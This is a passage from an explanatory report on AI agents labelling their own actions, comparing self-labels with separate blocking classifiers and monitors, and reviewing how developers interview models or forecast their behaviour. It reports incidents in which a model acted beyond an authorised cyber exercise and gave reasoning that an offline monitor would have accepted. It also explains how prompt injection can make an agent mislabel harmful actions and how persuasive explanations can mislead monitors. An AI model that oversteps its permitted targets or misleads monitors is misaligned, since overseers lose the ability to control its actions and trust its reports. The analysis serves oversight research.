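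Attackers can also put instructions in a web page, file or message that the agent reads, which is known as prompt injection. These instructions could lead the agent to propose a harmful action and label it safe, so the label may fail when the user most needs it. Models are becoming harder to mislead in this way. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 reports the best result so far on one outside test of prompt injection. But that result concerns the agent's actions, and developers would have to measure the reliability of its labels separately.

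### When a separate classifier decides

Alternatively, something other than the agent can rate the action. Fixed rules can block particular commands or folders, and a second model can judge cases the rules do not cover. The table compares these designs with the agent's own label.

| Who rates the action | What the rating rests on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | Everything it has read, and its own plan | One false belief or hostile text can affect both action and label |
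| A second model that reads the agent's reasoning | The action and the agent's explanation | A plausible but false explanation can mislead it |
| A second model that does not see the explanation | The user's requests and the proposed actions | It may lack context that the agent has |
| Fixed rules | The text or target of the action | They miss harmful actions that nobody anticipated |

Anthropic's incidents illustrate the weakness in the second row. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's offline monitor, which reviews transcripts after the fact, would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's conduct in one of the incidents outside the AISI test. The monitor would have accepted the justification in the model's reasoning. A separate classifier is therefore only partly independent if it relies on the agent's account of the facts.

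Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has had an automatic mode since 2026 that follows the third design. A classifier, run as a second model call, checks proposed actions before they run. It receives the user's messages and the actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's commentary and tool results so that neither a persuasive explanation nor hostile text in a file reaches the classifier directly. The classifier may therefore stop harmless work because it lacks the context that shows the work is harmless. It could also miss the same problems as the agent.

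This design might not have prevented the AISI incident. In a hacking exercise the user has asked for attacks, so a classifier has to identify which targets are real and which are allowed. A rule against contacting any system outside the exercise would not have required that judgement. After the incident, AISI stopped allowing internet access by default in its cyber tests.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguishes monitoring that reviews internal use afterwards from measures that block an action, such as sandboxes and blocking classifiers. An agent's label for its own action can help stop that action only with the second kind, because a blocking classifier runs before the action happens. If developers also keep the labels, reviewers can later compare them with the classifier's decisions and look first at the cases where they differ.

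### Interviews and forecasts in developers' reports

Developers interview their models before release, but mostly about matters other than their future behaviour. For the April 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic interviewed the model as part of a welfare assessment. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that in 83% of the interviews the model warned that its self-reports might be unreliable because training had shaped them. Anthropic treated the answers as evidence to compare with the model's behaviour and internal activity. That is a sensible way to treat a model's predictions about itself too, but these interviews concerned its preferences and moral status, and no later outcome could prove those answers right or wrong.

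The August *Risk Report* comes closer to oversight. In a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment", a Claude model comments on the company's case that the risk from misaligned models is low. The report's eight main claims concern matters such as hidden capabilities, known misalignment and the strength of safeguards, and the review comes after the overall rating. This order suggests that the review was a comment on the finished argument rather than one of its premises. Reviewing an argument also differs from forecasting one's own conduct, since a model can find a gap in the reasoning without knowing what it would do itself.

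OpenAI's September 2026 addendum on GPT-6.1 Sol contains a forecast of misaligned behaviour, based on a simulation of how the model is used in the company's internal coding work. The forecast is estimated from observed behaviour, so it does not depend on the model's beliefs or statements about itself, and OpenAI could compare it with later records of real use. There seems to be no published case of Google DeepMind interviewing a model about its future conduct and using the answers in a risk decision.

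None of the three developers appears to have published a comparison of a model's predictions about itself with its later behavior in deployment. They may make such comparisons internally, but without published results, outsiders cannot tell whether the predictions were accurate or whether a developer changed any decision because of them.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from the company's previous rating of "very low". Anthropic attributes the change to its greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.
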